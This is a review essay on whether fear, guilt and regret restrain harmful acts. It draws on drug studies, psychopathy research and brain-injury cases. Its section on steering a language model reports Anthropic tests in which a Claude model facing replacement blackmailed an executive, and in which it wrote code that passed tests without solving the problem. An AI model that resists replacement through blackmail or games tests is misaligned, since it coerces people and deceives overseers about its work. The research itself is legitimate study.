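Chlorpromazine does much more than slow the heart. It treats psychosis and makes people drowsy. A drowsy student might cheat because he makes less effort to resist, without feeling any less guilty. The drug also seems to dull pleasant feelings. In a 1962 experiment by Schachter and Ladd Wheeler, people who had taken it laughed less at a funny film.

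If chlorpromazine works by lowering arousal, raising arousal with adrenaline should have the opposite effect. The film experiment did not clearly show this. Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019), a critical blog post, points out that people given adrenaline were more amused than those given a placebo, as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schachter and Wheeler still concluded that their results consistently supported the theory. The evidence that a tranquilliser dulls people's feelings is better than the evidence that it does so by reducing bodily arousal, although adrenaline did help psychopathic prisoners learn to avoid errors that were punished.

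### Blaming the unease on a pill

Dienstbier tried to change what people thought their arousal meant, without changing the arousal itself. In an experiment he and Munter published in 1971, 105 first-year students believed they were in a study of how a vitamin-like drug affects vision. All of them swallowed a placebo. Some read that the drug might make their hands tremble, hearts beat faster, faces flush and stomachs flutter. The others read about side effects unrelated to arousal.

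The students then took a vocabulary test that was much harder than it looked, and nearly all failed. They had heard that a "board of psychologists" wanted to interview students with especially poor vocabularies. Later they got their graded papers back with the correct answers, and had seven minutes to tidy the papers up with a pencil and an eraser. The experimenter told them not to change any answers, and pressure-sensitive paper recorded whether they did.

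Of the students who expected the pill to arouse them, 49% changed at least one answer, compared with 27% of the others. Dienstbier explains the difference like this:

1. A student thinks about changing an answer and feels uneasy.
2. Normally he takes the unease for fear, shame or guilt about cheating, and he leaves the answer alone.
3. If he expects a fluttering stomach from the pill, he takes the same unease for a side effect.
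4. The unease then gives him no reason to stop, so he cheats.

On this interpretation, unease normally stopped 45% of the students who would otherwise have cheated (22 of every 49). The true figure could be higher, since some students may not have believed the story about the pill. It could also be much lower. If the two groups were about the same size, the real difference in cheating could plausibly range from about 4 to 40 percentage points.

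The experiment supports part of each side's view. Unease seems to have stopped some students from cheating, contrary to the claim that bad feelings merely accompany decisions. But it stopped them only while they thought the unease was about cheating, as we would expect if feelings work as information. Dienstbier's students had a real opportunity to cheat, unlike the forecasters in Teper, Tullett and colleagues' experiment.

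The story about the pill may also have made students more or less aroused. Dienstbier thinks this unlikely, because he and his colleagues presented the side effects as uncertain, but he acknowledges that no test could fully rule it out. The story might also have drawn attention to bodily symptoms. He checked this in a later experiment with men, some of whom took no pill and only rated the same symptoms. Rating the symptoms had no effect on cheating, while the men who could blame a pill again cheated far more than those who could not.

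This check does not rule out the possibility that the pill served as an excuse. Someone who believes he has taken a stimulating drug may feel less responsible for what he does in the next hour, just as people excuse things they did when drunk. He would then cheat more even if he recognised his unease as guilt.

The difference in the first experiment also came almost entirely from the men. Dienstbier suspected that the board of psychologists had frightened the women so much that the pill made no difference to them. In 1972 he reported an experiment with four levels of threat, and at the lower levels women who could blame the pill also cheated more. The effect has appeared in several experiments, all from the same laboratory.

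Other uses of the same method have produced mixed results. Richard Nisbett and Schachter found in 1966 that people who expected a pill to arouse them tolerated more electric shock. In 1970, Michael Storms and Nisbett reported that insomniacs fell asleep sooner if they could blame a pill for their restlessness, but Kellogg and Baron tried to repeat that result in 1975 and found the reverse.

### Telling people what their unease means

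Dienstbier and his colleagues also tried to change how students explained their unease without using a pill. Before the vocabulary test, they gave students a passage to read, supposedly as a comprehension test. One version said that people feel tense when they consider acting against their own values. Another said that the tension is left over from childhood, when the same behaviour would have brought punishment, and that the danger may no longer exist. A control group read a passage unrelated to morality.

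In the first two experiments, both moral passages increased cheating. Of the 143 students who read one, 36% cheated, compared with 18% of the 77 in the control group. Dienstbier suspected that thinking about right and wrong had made students resent the board of psychologists, whose threat to follow their careers seemed unfair in a one-hour experiment. So he replaced the board with a graduate student who needed accurate data for his dissertation. This time, 12% of those who had read a moral passage cheated, compared with 29% of the control group. Thinking harder about morality may make a person behave worse if he concludes that the other side behaved badly first.

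In the last experiment of the series, the researchers made the difference between the two passages clearer.

| Passage | Cheated |
|---|---|
| Tension comes from one's own values | 15% |
| Tension is left over from childhood punishment | 30% |
| Nothing about morality | 31% |

Dienstbier takes this as further evidence that the meaning of the feeling matters. But students who read that their unease was out of date cheated no more than the control group. If unease had been holding the control group back, discrediting it should have increased cheating. Perhaps the passage convinced no one, or perhaps students already thought of their unease that way. The passage about values did reduce cheating, but it could have done so simply by reminding students of their values.

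With children, he used a slot car, an electric toy that runs along a groove in a track. He asked each child to watch an old, fragile car to prevent an accident, waited until the child's attention wandered, and made the car crash. He then told some children that they might feel unhappy because of what they had done, and others that they might feel bad because the experimenter knew about it. Afterwards the children had to watch a new car for twelve minutes behind a door locked from the inside, believing that nobody could find out whether they did.

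Among pairs of twins, the child who had heard that the bad feeling came from his own behaviour neglected the car for 177 seconds on average, and his twin for 322. In a version with children who were not twins, the averages were 80 and 187 seconds, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The messages also told children that watching the car was something to feel good or bad about, and one message may have made the job seem more important. When Dienstbier tried to avoid this problem by telling stories about other temptations, he found no difference in children from the second to the seventh grade.

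He suggests that young children may not connect guilt after an act with reluctance to commit it. The psychologist Rachel Karniol had told him that the guilt children showed in made-up stories about wrongdoing was unrelated to how well they resisted temptation. Distress afterwards also predicted restraint poorly in Solomon's dogs.

### Lorazepam and opinions about killing

Lorazepam, a drug prescribed for anxiety, strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that makes nerve cells less active. *A Dose of Ruthlessness* (Perkins, Leonard and colleagues, 2013) tested how doses of 1 mg and 2 mg affected 40 healthy volunteers' answers to imaginary dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person could gain something by directly harming someone else. In others the harm was more remote, and the rest involved no moral question.

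The higher the dose of lorazepam, the more willing people were to endorse direct harm, whether the harm would save more lives or was merely selfish. The drug had no significant effect on answers to the other dilemmas. Lorazepam makes people sleepy, but it slowed their answers by about the same amount in all three kinds of dilemma, which suggests that sleepiness alone does not explain the result.

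Perkins and colleagues concluded that anxiety generally inhibits people from harming others. Their experiment makes this plausible, but lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, may also have made participants worry less about what the experimenter would think of them. Admitting that you approve of a selfish killing takes some nerve, so the drug may have made people more candid without making them more likely to harm anyone.

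*Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* reports a later study in which 31 people considered whether it was permissible for them to do something and whether it was permissible for someone else to do it. Lorazepam had a larger effect when the question was about their own choice. A change in people's moral principles should have affected both answers about equally, so the difference suggests that the drug makes people less reluctant to do certain things themselves.

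In *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*, Martinez, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave people lorazepam on one occasion and a placebo on another. Neither the participants nor the experimenters testing them knew which was which. The drug did not significantly change how much blame or praise people gave, how sensitive they were to injustice, or how they did on a test of automatic moral associations. The study asked different questions from the 2013 experiment, and the two results are compatible if lorazepam makes people more willing to say they would do wrong without changing their view of right and wrong.

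Lorazepam may also affect how responsible people feel. In *The anti-anxiety drug lorazepam changes implicit behaviors but not explicit evaluations*, Chen, Martínez and colleagues found that the drug affected an indirect measure of the sense of agency in people acting under pressure from an authority, but not what those people said about their agency. If the drug weakens the link people perceive between themselves and an act, it could make harm easier to endorse for a reason other than reduced anxiety.

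The heart drug propranolol is a harder problem for the idea that bodily arousal restrains people. It blocks some of the effects of adrenaline, such as a pounding heart and shaking hands. If a pounding heart makes people recoil from harm, propranolol should make them more willing to approve of it. In a double-blind experiment, volunteers who had taken it were less willing to approve of harming one person to save others. The researchers concluded that emotional arousal does not drive people's aversion to harming others. Propranolol also reaches the brain, so its effect may not involve the heart, but the result contradicts the simplest version of Schachter's theory.

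These experiments measured only opinions. A 1988 experiment by Gantner and Taylor measured behaviour, using diazepam, a close relative of lorazepam. Men competed in a reaction-time game and chose how strong a shock their opponent would receive if he lost. Those who had taken diazepam chose stronger shocks. This fits the view that anxiety restrains aggression, but diazepam can also impair judgement much as alcohol does, so the men may have chosen stronger shocks because they thought less about the consequences, rather than because they felt less anxious.

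### Citalopram and shocks for money

Serotonin, a chemical messenger, seems to help people and animals hold back from actions that could turn out badly. According to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, rats with depleted serotonin became insensitive to punishment. People usually act less readily or more slowly when they expect something unpleasant, but modest serotonin depletion removed this hesitation.

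In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave people a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, to increase serotonin's effects. They compared it with a placebo and with a drug that acts on a different chemical messenger. After citalopram, people were more likely to say that killing one person to save several was forbidden, but only when the killing was emotionally vivid, such as pushing a man to his death.

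The same volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so someone who turns down £2 out of £10 gives up £2 to make the other player lose £8. The volunteers rejected fewer unfair offers on citalopram. Crockett and colleagues took this as a sign that the volunteers were less willing to harm the other player. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes a matching result, in which people with lowered serotonin rejected more offers. But someone who just wants the £2, or who resents unfairness less, would also accept the offer.

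In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used physical pain instead. They tested 175 healthy adults, about half in an experiment on citalopram and the rest in one on levodopa, which raises dopamine. Participants repeatedly chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The shocks were sometimes for the person choosing and sometimes for an anonymous stranger, but the person choosing always kept the money. The researchers carried out one randomly selected choice, so any choice could have real consequences.

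| | Money given up to prevent a shock to oneself | Money given up to prevent a shock to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | about 35p | about 44p |
| Citalopram | about 60p | about 73p |

Suppose someone could earn an extra £5 by giving a stranger ten more shocks. He takes the money if he counts the harm of each shock as 44p, since the total is £4.40, but refuses if he counts it as 73p, since the total is then £7.30. Here a drug changed whether people would hurt somebody for money, and not only how they answered hypothetical trolley problems.

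It is much less clear that citalopram did this by making them feel guiltier. It raised the amount of money people would give up to prevent a shock by about 70% when the shock was to themselves and by about two thirds when it was to a stranger. Guilt does not explain the first increase, because a shock to oneself harms no one else. A general reluctance to cause pain would explain both. Levodopa, by contrast, mainly reduced the extra money people would give up to spare a stranger rather than themselves.

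Citalopram may not have changed people's feelings. When Crockett and other colleagues lowered serotonin in an earlier experiment, people rejected more unfair offers, but their reported mood stayed the same. Citalopram could likewise make people give more weight to harm in their decisions without making harm feel worse to them. The drug also treats depression, which often involves excessive guilt, so it would be an odd treatment if it made people gentler by making them feel worse. But a single dose can have different effects from several weeks of treatment, and some patients feel more anxious at first.

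The 2010 and 2015 experiments used very different tasks and found effects in the same direction, which makes a chance result less likely. But Crockett led both, and the evidence would be more convincing if an independent group replicated the shock experiment.

### Steering a language model

Researchers can intervene more precisely on language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. These models represent concepts as patterns of activity in their artificial neurons. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for patterns that correspond to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

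They had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in neutral text. The result is an "emotion vector", a list of numbers that describes how activity differs when the text involves, say, desperation. To steer the model, they add the vector while the model is running:

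new activity = old activity + strength × emotion vector.

A negative strength weakens the pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

Steering changed the model's stated preferences between tasks. The researchers scored tasks with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict who will win. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed a task raised the task's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the model would otherwise pick a task half the time, these changes mean it would pick the task about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

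Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, also reports tests of harmful behaviour. In one, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening "desperate" or weakening "nervous" raised the rate, while strengthening "calm" lowered it.

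In a second set of experiments, the model faced programming tasks it could not complete honestly. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made it more likely to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem, sometimes with reasoning that read as composed and methodical. Weakening the "calm" pattern also increased this kind of cheating, but the text included outbursts in capital letters. The tone of the output therefore did not reliably show which pattern had produced it.

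These results show that something like nervousness can restrain harmful behaviour in a system that may have no feelings. They are weaker evidence about people. The vectors come from stories, where desperate characters do drastic things and nervous ones hesitate, so adding "desperate" may make the model continue that kind of plot. Subtracting "nervous" may push the model past neutral towards the opposite of nervousness, such as boldness. In that case, the extra blackmail does not show how much blackmail ordinary nervousness had been preventing.

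Anthropic ran the blackmail tests on an unreleased snapshot of its own model, Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly. Anthropic says the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

### Bad feelings that prevent harm and bad feelings that cause it

Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant in people, but their counterparts in the model had opposite effects on blackmail. Experiments on people found a similar difference. Dienstbier found that students who could blame a placebo pill for their arousal cheated more. He also describes a 1978 experiment in which Younger and Doob gave the same kind of placebo to people who had a chance to be aggressive, and it made them *less* aggressive. Arousal apparently restrained cheating but encouraged aggression. In other research he reviews, arousal from exercise or loud noise made people more aggressive.

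We can call a negative state inhibiting if it makes a harmful act less likely and driving if it makes the act more likely. Suppose a person commits the act if

gain + driving feelings > inhibiting feelings + other reasons against it.

Now give the same pill, which halves every bad feeling, to a desperate blackmailer and to the clerk by the handbag.

| | Gain | Driving | Inhibiting | Other reasons against | Result |
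|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer before the pill | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Acts (8 > 7) |
| Blackmailer after the pill | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | Refrains (5 < 5.5) |
| Clerk before the pill | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Refrains (4 < 5) |
| Clerk after the pill | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | Acts (4 > 3.5) |

A drug's average effect on harm depends partly on who takes it and what they are tempted to do. Suppose a pill stops blackmailers from blackmailing but leads clerks to steal. An experiment that gave it to equal numbers of both could find no average effect on harm, even though the pill changed what everyone did.

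The same emotion can restrain harmful action or prompt it. Fear of getting caught discourages a clerk from taking money out of a bag, because leaving it there keeps her safe. Once she has taken the money and a cleaner has seen her, the same fear might drive her to threaten the cleaner. The effect of fear depends on which act seems likely to remove the danger. Guilt can also prompt harmful action, as when someone lies to hide what he feels guilty about.

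The strength of a feeling can matter too. In Anthropic's tests, moderately strengthening the "anger" vector increased blackmail. At high strength, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail might conclude that extreme anger made the model safer.

Feelings that restrain harmful action can also prevent acts that protect people. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan raised this worry about citalopram. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, who tackled a terrorist on Flight 253 while other passengers stayed in their seats, would have done so if he had been averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence they relied on concerned harm to innocent people in hypothetical dilemmas, and that hardly anyone thinks it wrong to overpower a terrorist. It argues that the other passengers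 stayed seated because they were afraid, not because they thought it wrong to act, and that a drug that calmed them might have led more of them to help.

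## People who feel little fear or remorse

Some people feel little fear or remorse for most of their lives, because of their temperament or a brain injury. Researchers can study their behavior over many years, whereas a dose of lorazepam wears off within a day or so. If fear and remorse restrain people, those who lack them should do more harm, other things being equal. But people who lack these feelings usually differ from others in other ways as well.

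### Psychopathy and punished errors

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse with reckless, antisocial behaviour. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley shaped the modern idea of it with his book *The Mask of Sanity*. He described the typical psychopath as incapable of anxiety, according to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* The psychologist David Lykken tested whether this lack of anxiety makes psychopathic people bad at avoiding punishment.

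*For Distinguished Contributions to Psychophysiology* (1998), the Society for Psychophysiological Research's tribute to Lykken, describes a maze he built from the parts of a pinball machine. At each of its 20 steps, one of four choices moved the person on to the next step, and one of the three wrong choices gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants learned the right path as quickly as other people but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Lykken published the research in 1957. In another part of it, psychopathic participants sweated less when they heard a buzzer signalling that a shock was coming.

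Lykken proposed that psychopaths develop little anxiety about punishment, so nothing holds them back when a punishable act may also bring a reward. The reinforcement account would predict this for someone whose fear is weak. But in Lykken's maze test, a shock didn't slow anyone's progress, so a person who simply minded shocks less had less reason to avoid them.

Frank Schmauk (1970) punished wrong choices with a shock, the experimenter's disapproval, or a loss of money. Psychopathic men with low anxiety reacted weakly to the shock and the disapproval, and were poor at avoiding the errors that led to them. When errors lost them money, they avoided them about as well as other men did. A penalty can therefore influence such people if they care about what they stand to lose.

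Joseph Newman and David Kosson (1986) traced the problem to attention. They showed prisoners two-digit numbers. Pressing a button won money for some numbers and lost it for others, and the prisoners had to learn which were which by trial and error. Psychopathic prisoners pressed for more of the losing numbers than other prisoners did. In another version, prisoners could only lose money, either by pressing at the wrong time or by failing to press at the right time. Psychopathic prisoners did as well as the others in this version, although a lack of fear should have hurt them in both. Newman and Kosson concluded that psychopathic people who are pursuing a reward fail to take in signs that they should stop.

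In a card game that Newman and two colleagues described the following year, players won on most of the early cards, then lost more and more often, and could quit at any time. Psychopathic prisoners tended to play on long after the odds had turned against them. But when they saw a record of their results and had to wait five seconds before the next card, they stopped about as early as other prisoners. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes research showing that psychopathic people, like most people, also startle more when they are attending to a sign of threat.

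Attention probably isn't the whole explanation, because poor avoidance seems to occur mainly in psychopathic people with low anxiety, as *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* points out. If it were, psychopathic people could feel fear but often wouldn't notice what should frighten them. But the evidence for weak fear is itself inconsistent. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* reports that "primary" psychopaths, whom researchers usually describe as low in anxiety, learned to react to a signal of threat, while "secondary" psychopaths reacted weakly. Both groups had larger amygdala responses than the control group.

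People's bodily reactions can also differ from what they say. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* describes highly psychopathic criminals whose skin barely reacted to faces associated with something unpleasant. Those with the weakest reactions still rated these faces more negatively than other faces. They may have preferred the other faces without having the usual bodily aversion to these, or given the answer they thought a normal person would give.

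Some people with psychopathic traits may even like being frightened. In *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros (2025) tested 211 members of the public. Those with more callous and manipulative traits rated frightening pictures less negatively (r = 0.37) and were quicker to make an approach response to them. Participants as a whole still rated the pictures negatively, with an average of 1.78 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Someone who finds danger exciting might report a lot of fear on a questionnaire without being restrained by it.

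### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

James Blair thought that psychopaths mainly lack a reaction to other people's distress, rather than a fear of being punished themselves. He borrowed the idea from researchers of animal behaviour such as Konrad Lorenz, who described dogs that stop attacking when their opponent bares its throat. Blair proposed that people have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism". When a boy hits his sister and she cries, her distress makes him want to draw back, which interrupts the attack. Once he associates hitting with this unpleasant reaction, just thinking about hitting triggers it. He then feels that hitting is bad in itself, and would think so even if his parents allowed it.

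In Blair's theory, guilt and empathy also develop from this reaction. A child born without it could learn that hitting leads to punishment, but his victim's tears would not stop him, and he would see little difference between hitting someone and breaking any other rule.

Blair and three colleagues (1997) measured how much men in custody sweated when they saw pictures of people in distress, of threats such as a pointed gun, and of neutral objects. Psychopathic men reacted less than the others to distress but about as much to threats, which favours Blair's theory over Lykken's. A more recent experiment, *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy*, gives Blair's theory less support. The 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without it did not differ in how fearful faces affected the speed of their responses. The two results are compatible because sweating and speed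 are different measures, but if psychopaths are insensitive to other people's distress, this does not show up in every test.

The theory also predicts that psychopaths will not distinguish acts that hurt people from acts that merely break a convention, such as talking in class. In a small 1995 study, Blair found that they did not, but they treated both kinds as seriously wrong. He had expected them to treat both as mere rule-breaking, and he suspected that they wanted to seem reformed. Eyal Aharoni and two colleagues (2012) removed that incentive by telling prisoners in advance how many acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them. Psychopathic prisoners then sorted the list about as well as other prisoners.

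Psychopaths may know that an act is wrong but give that little weight. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites evidence for this from dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Psychopathy was linked to what people said they would do, but not to what they judged right.

### Feeling regret without using it

*Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* (Baskin-Sommers, Stuppy-Sullivan and Buckholtz, 2016) distinguishes feeling regret after a choice from using expected regret to make one. The participants were 62 men with some history of antisocial behaviour, just over half of whom had been in prison. A questionnaire measured how psychopathic they were. The men repeatedly chose between two wheels that offered different numbers of points, learned what the other wheel would have given them, and rated how they felt.

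Men who scored high on psychopathy felt at least as bad as the others when the gambling wheel they had rejected would have paid more. But they did not use the prospect of regret to guide their choices. Joshua Buckholtz, one of the researchers, described this as almost "a blindness to future regret" in the Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017).

Anticipated regret can decide a choice between two gambles that are equal on average. Suppose a player wins 70 points 80% of the time on wheel A and otherwise loses 210, while on wheel B he wins 50 points 64% of the time and otherwise loses 50. Each wheel is worth 14 points on average. If he picks A and loses when B would have won, he ends up 260 points worse off than if he had picked B. Picking B can leave him at most 120 points worse off than picking A, so someone who dreads regret will probably pick B.

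But A brings larger, rarer regrets than B, and if the wheels spin independently, both choices carry the same average regret of 44.8 points. Picking B to avoid regret therefore makes sense only if large regrets count for more than their size in points. A man who picks A may be unable to foresee regret, or he may foresee it but give large regrets no extra weight. The experiment is better evidence that psychopathic men don't act on expected regret than that they can't predict it.

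Men whose choices took less account of regret had been to prison more often, but how bad they felt afterwards was not linked to how often they had been there. Solomon's laboratory found something similar in dogs. Hitting them some time after they ate forbidden meat made them miserable but did little to stop them from eating it. The men had been to prison before the experiment, though, so perhaps years there had made some of them care less about points in a game.

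The regret in this experiment was also about people's own losses. Arielle Baskin-Sommers stresses in Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths Can Regret Bad Decisions, But Don’t Learn From Them* that such regret does not imply remorse for hurting others. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* comes closer to measuring guilt. In a trust game, people with more psychopathic traits on one questionnaire said they would have felt less guilty about returning less money to their partner (r = −0.33), and they did return less (r = −0.26). A second questionnaire showed no reliable link with expected guilt, so the evidence is weak. It also can't show whether people kept more money because they felt less guilt or because they cared less about their partner in the first place.

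### What Hare's checklist predicts

The standard measure of psychopathy is a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, which clinicians fill in from interviews and records. Its items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers emotional and interpersonal traits such as callousness, lack of remorse, superficial charm and lying. Factor 2 covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a history of antisocial behaviour. Because a criminal record raises the score, psychopaths do more harm partly by definition. A fairer test is whether Factor 1 predicts harm.

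*Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact* (Camp, Skeem and colleagues, 2010) combined 32 results from 10,555 people. After allowing for the overlap between the two scales, violent people scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than non-violent people on social deviance (roughly Factor 2), but only 0.11 higher on emotional and interpersonal traits. With differences of this size, a randomly chosen violent person would score higher than a randomly chosen non-violent person about 61% of the time on social deviance and 53% on emotional and interpersonal traits, compared with 50% by chance. Callousness did not make people with a long antisocial history more dangerous than that history alone would suggest.

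*The efficacy of violence prediction* (Yang, Wong and Coid, 2010) compared nine risk assessments and their subscales. All predicted violence moderately well except Factor 1, which did no better than chance among men. *Predicting Institutional Violence* reports a similar result from a Mexican prison, where Factor 2 predicted violence over three months but Factor 1 did not reach significance.

The pattern has exceptions. Leistico, Salekin and colleagues (2007) combined 95 studies and found that both factors had moderate links with antisocial conduct in general. Since people who score high on one factor tend to score high on the other, Factor 2 may account for some of Factor 1's link. *The Role of Psychopathy in Subtypes of Aggression and Gun Violence* studied people recovering from violent injuries and found that the emotional traits were associated with reactive gun violence, which responds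 to a provocation. This is surprising if people with these traits stand out for their coldness.

Taken at face value, the meta-analyses count against the claim that people without remorse are dangerous. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* describes Factor 1 traits as making people especially prone to repeated violence despite sanctions, which seems overstated. Fear and remorse may still restrain some people, because a real effect could produce a weak prediction in several ways.

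A lack of fear may already have produced the criminal record. Suppose that 60% of fearless men and 20% of fearful men have long records, and that the record alone determines how likely a man is to reoffend.

| | Have a long record | Reoffend with a long record | Reoffend with a short record | Reoffend overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearless men | 60% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| Fearful men | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |

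Fearless men reoffend almost twice as often as fearful men, but a researcher who compared men with similar criminal records would find no difference. That comparison would miss fear's effect if fear had kept most fearful men from committing a first offence.

This cannot explain why Factor 1 predicted violence so poorly among men in Yang and colleagues' comparison, where it was used alone. The choice of people to study might explain it, because researchers mostly use the checklist on people who have already committed crimes. A fearful man who ended up in prison anyway probably had an unusually strong motive or a violent temper, so he may be as dangerous as a fearless prisoner. Fear could therefore restrain many people outside prison even if it doesn't predict which prisoners will be violent.

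Factor 1 is also a poor measure of fear. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of male offenders' physical reactions to threats. Reactions were weaker in men with higher Factor 1 scores (r = −0.22, from 1,112 men) and unrelated to Factor 2 (r = −0.005, from 801). So men who react weakly to threats tend to have more of the Factor 1 traits, which predict violence poorly, and this seems to count against Lykken.

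But a correlation of −0.22 means Factor 1 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in these reactions. Suppose weak reactions to threat have a correlation of 0.3 with violence, which would be a substantial link. If Factor 1 is linked to violence only through these reactions, its correlation with violence should be about 0.22 × 0.3, or 0.07. With equal numbers of violent and non-violent people, this is a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 that Camp and colleagues found. Their result is compatible with fear having a fair amount of influence, though many other things could produce so small a difference.

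### Somatic markers and the gambling task

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind and above the eyes, can badly impair a person's decisions without lowering their intelligence. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost some of this tissue when surgeons removed a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could think of sensible solutions to social problems. But he could not keep a job, lost his savings in a reckless business venture, and went through two divorces. He seemed to feel very little about any of this.

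Damasio explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis, which he presented to general readers in *Descartes' Error* (1994). When an act turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with a racing heart. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links this reaction to the kind of situation that produced it. When the person later considers a similar act, this region brings back the bodily state, or a faint copy of it within the brain. This marks the option as bad before the person has worked out its consequences, though they may not notice the marker. Elliot could still work out the consequences, but on this theory no option felt worse to him than any other.

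Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues introduced the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to measure the problem. A player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks and tries to win as much play money as possible.

| Decks | Gain per card | Average loss per ten cards | Result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually start with decks A and B and then move to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage tend to stay with A and B. The patients sweat after a loss, much as healthy players do, but only the healthy players also come to sweat *before* they draw from a bad deck. Like the psychopathic men studied by Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, the patients react to bad results, but the prospect of bad results doesn't guide their next choice.

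In 1997 Bechara and colleagues stopped the game at intervals to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat, and to avoid the bad decks, before they could explain why. Three of them chose well without ever working out the rules, while three patients worked out the rules and still chose badly. This looked like strong evidence that a bodily feeling can hold someone back when knowledge does not.

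Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) doubted that the healthy players had known so little. The earlier experiment had asked vague, open questions, so they repeated the game with 20 healthy people and asked them to rate each deck and estimate its average result. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and they often knew this before they consistently chose those decks. Players' sweating might therefore result from what they knew. Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues replied in 2005 that conscious knowledge and bodily markers can work side by side, and that the objection does not explain the patients who knew the rules and still lost. Their point about the patients is fair, but they concede the most striking part of the original claim, that the body steers people before they know anything.

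The patients' problem may be that they are slow to unlearn a reward, not that they have no feeling about the future. In the original order of cards, one of the bad decks brings no loss until the ninth card, so players first learn to like it and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people.

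A learner with no feelings could also pass the test. After eight wins of $100, the learner that moved its stored value a fifth of the way toward each result would value that deck at about 83. The ninth card brings a net loss of $1,150, which lowers the value to about −163, and the learner leaves the deck. The task can therefore identify people who fail to adjust to bad results, but it doesn't show that a bad feeling makes everyone else adjust.

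Players in the gambling task also harmed only themselves, and Elliot mainly harmed his own finances. The best evidence on whether brain injuries in adulthood lead people to harm others may be a 1996 study of Vietnam veterans by Jordan Grafman and colleagues. Men with wounds to this part of the brain scored higher for aggression than men with wounds elsewhere or no wounds, though their aggression was mostly verbal.

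### Early damage and missing regret

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999), who worked with Damasio, described a woman and a man with prefrontal damage from infancy. A car had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and the man had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable families, and their siblings developed normally. Both went on to lie, steal, abuse other people physically and verbally, and neglect their children. Neither showed guilt or remorse.

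Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems like young children, mostly about how to avoid punishment. A natural interpretation is that people need a working emotional response to learn morality, but can keep much of what they learned if they later lose that response. If so, Elliot was fairly harmless because he had grown up able to feel guilt.

But these were only two people, chosen because their behaviour was so bad. Children with similar injuries who turned out well would have been less likely to come to a neurologist's attention. The two patients also failed to plan, could not hold down jobs and did not respond to punishment. Their lack of remorse may have been just one of many effects of the injury, and perhaps not the one that made them steal.

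Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2004) had patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the area Damasio studied, play the game with two wheels. Healthy people who won 50 points were unhappy if the other wheel would have given them 200. The patients were pleased to win and sorry to lose, but their feelings didn't depend on what the other wheel would have given them. Unlike healthy people, they also didn't make choices to avoid regret.

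The review *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* reports that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt regret more intensely than other people in this kind of game but made less use of it.

| | Regret after a bad choice | Use of expected regret | Known for harming others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Normal | Normal | No |
| Psychopathic men | Normal or stronger | Weak | Yes |
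| Patients with orbitofrontal damage | Absent | Weak | Some of them |
| People with obsessive-compulsive disorder | Stronger | Weak | No |

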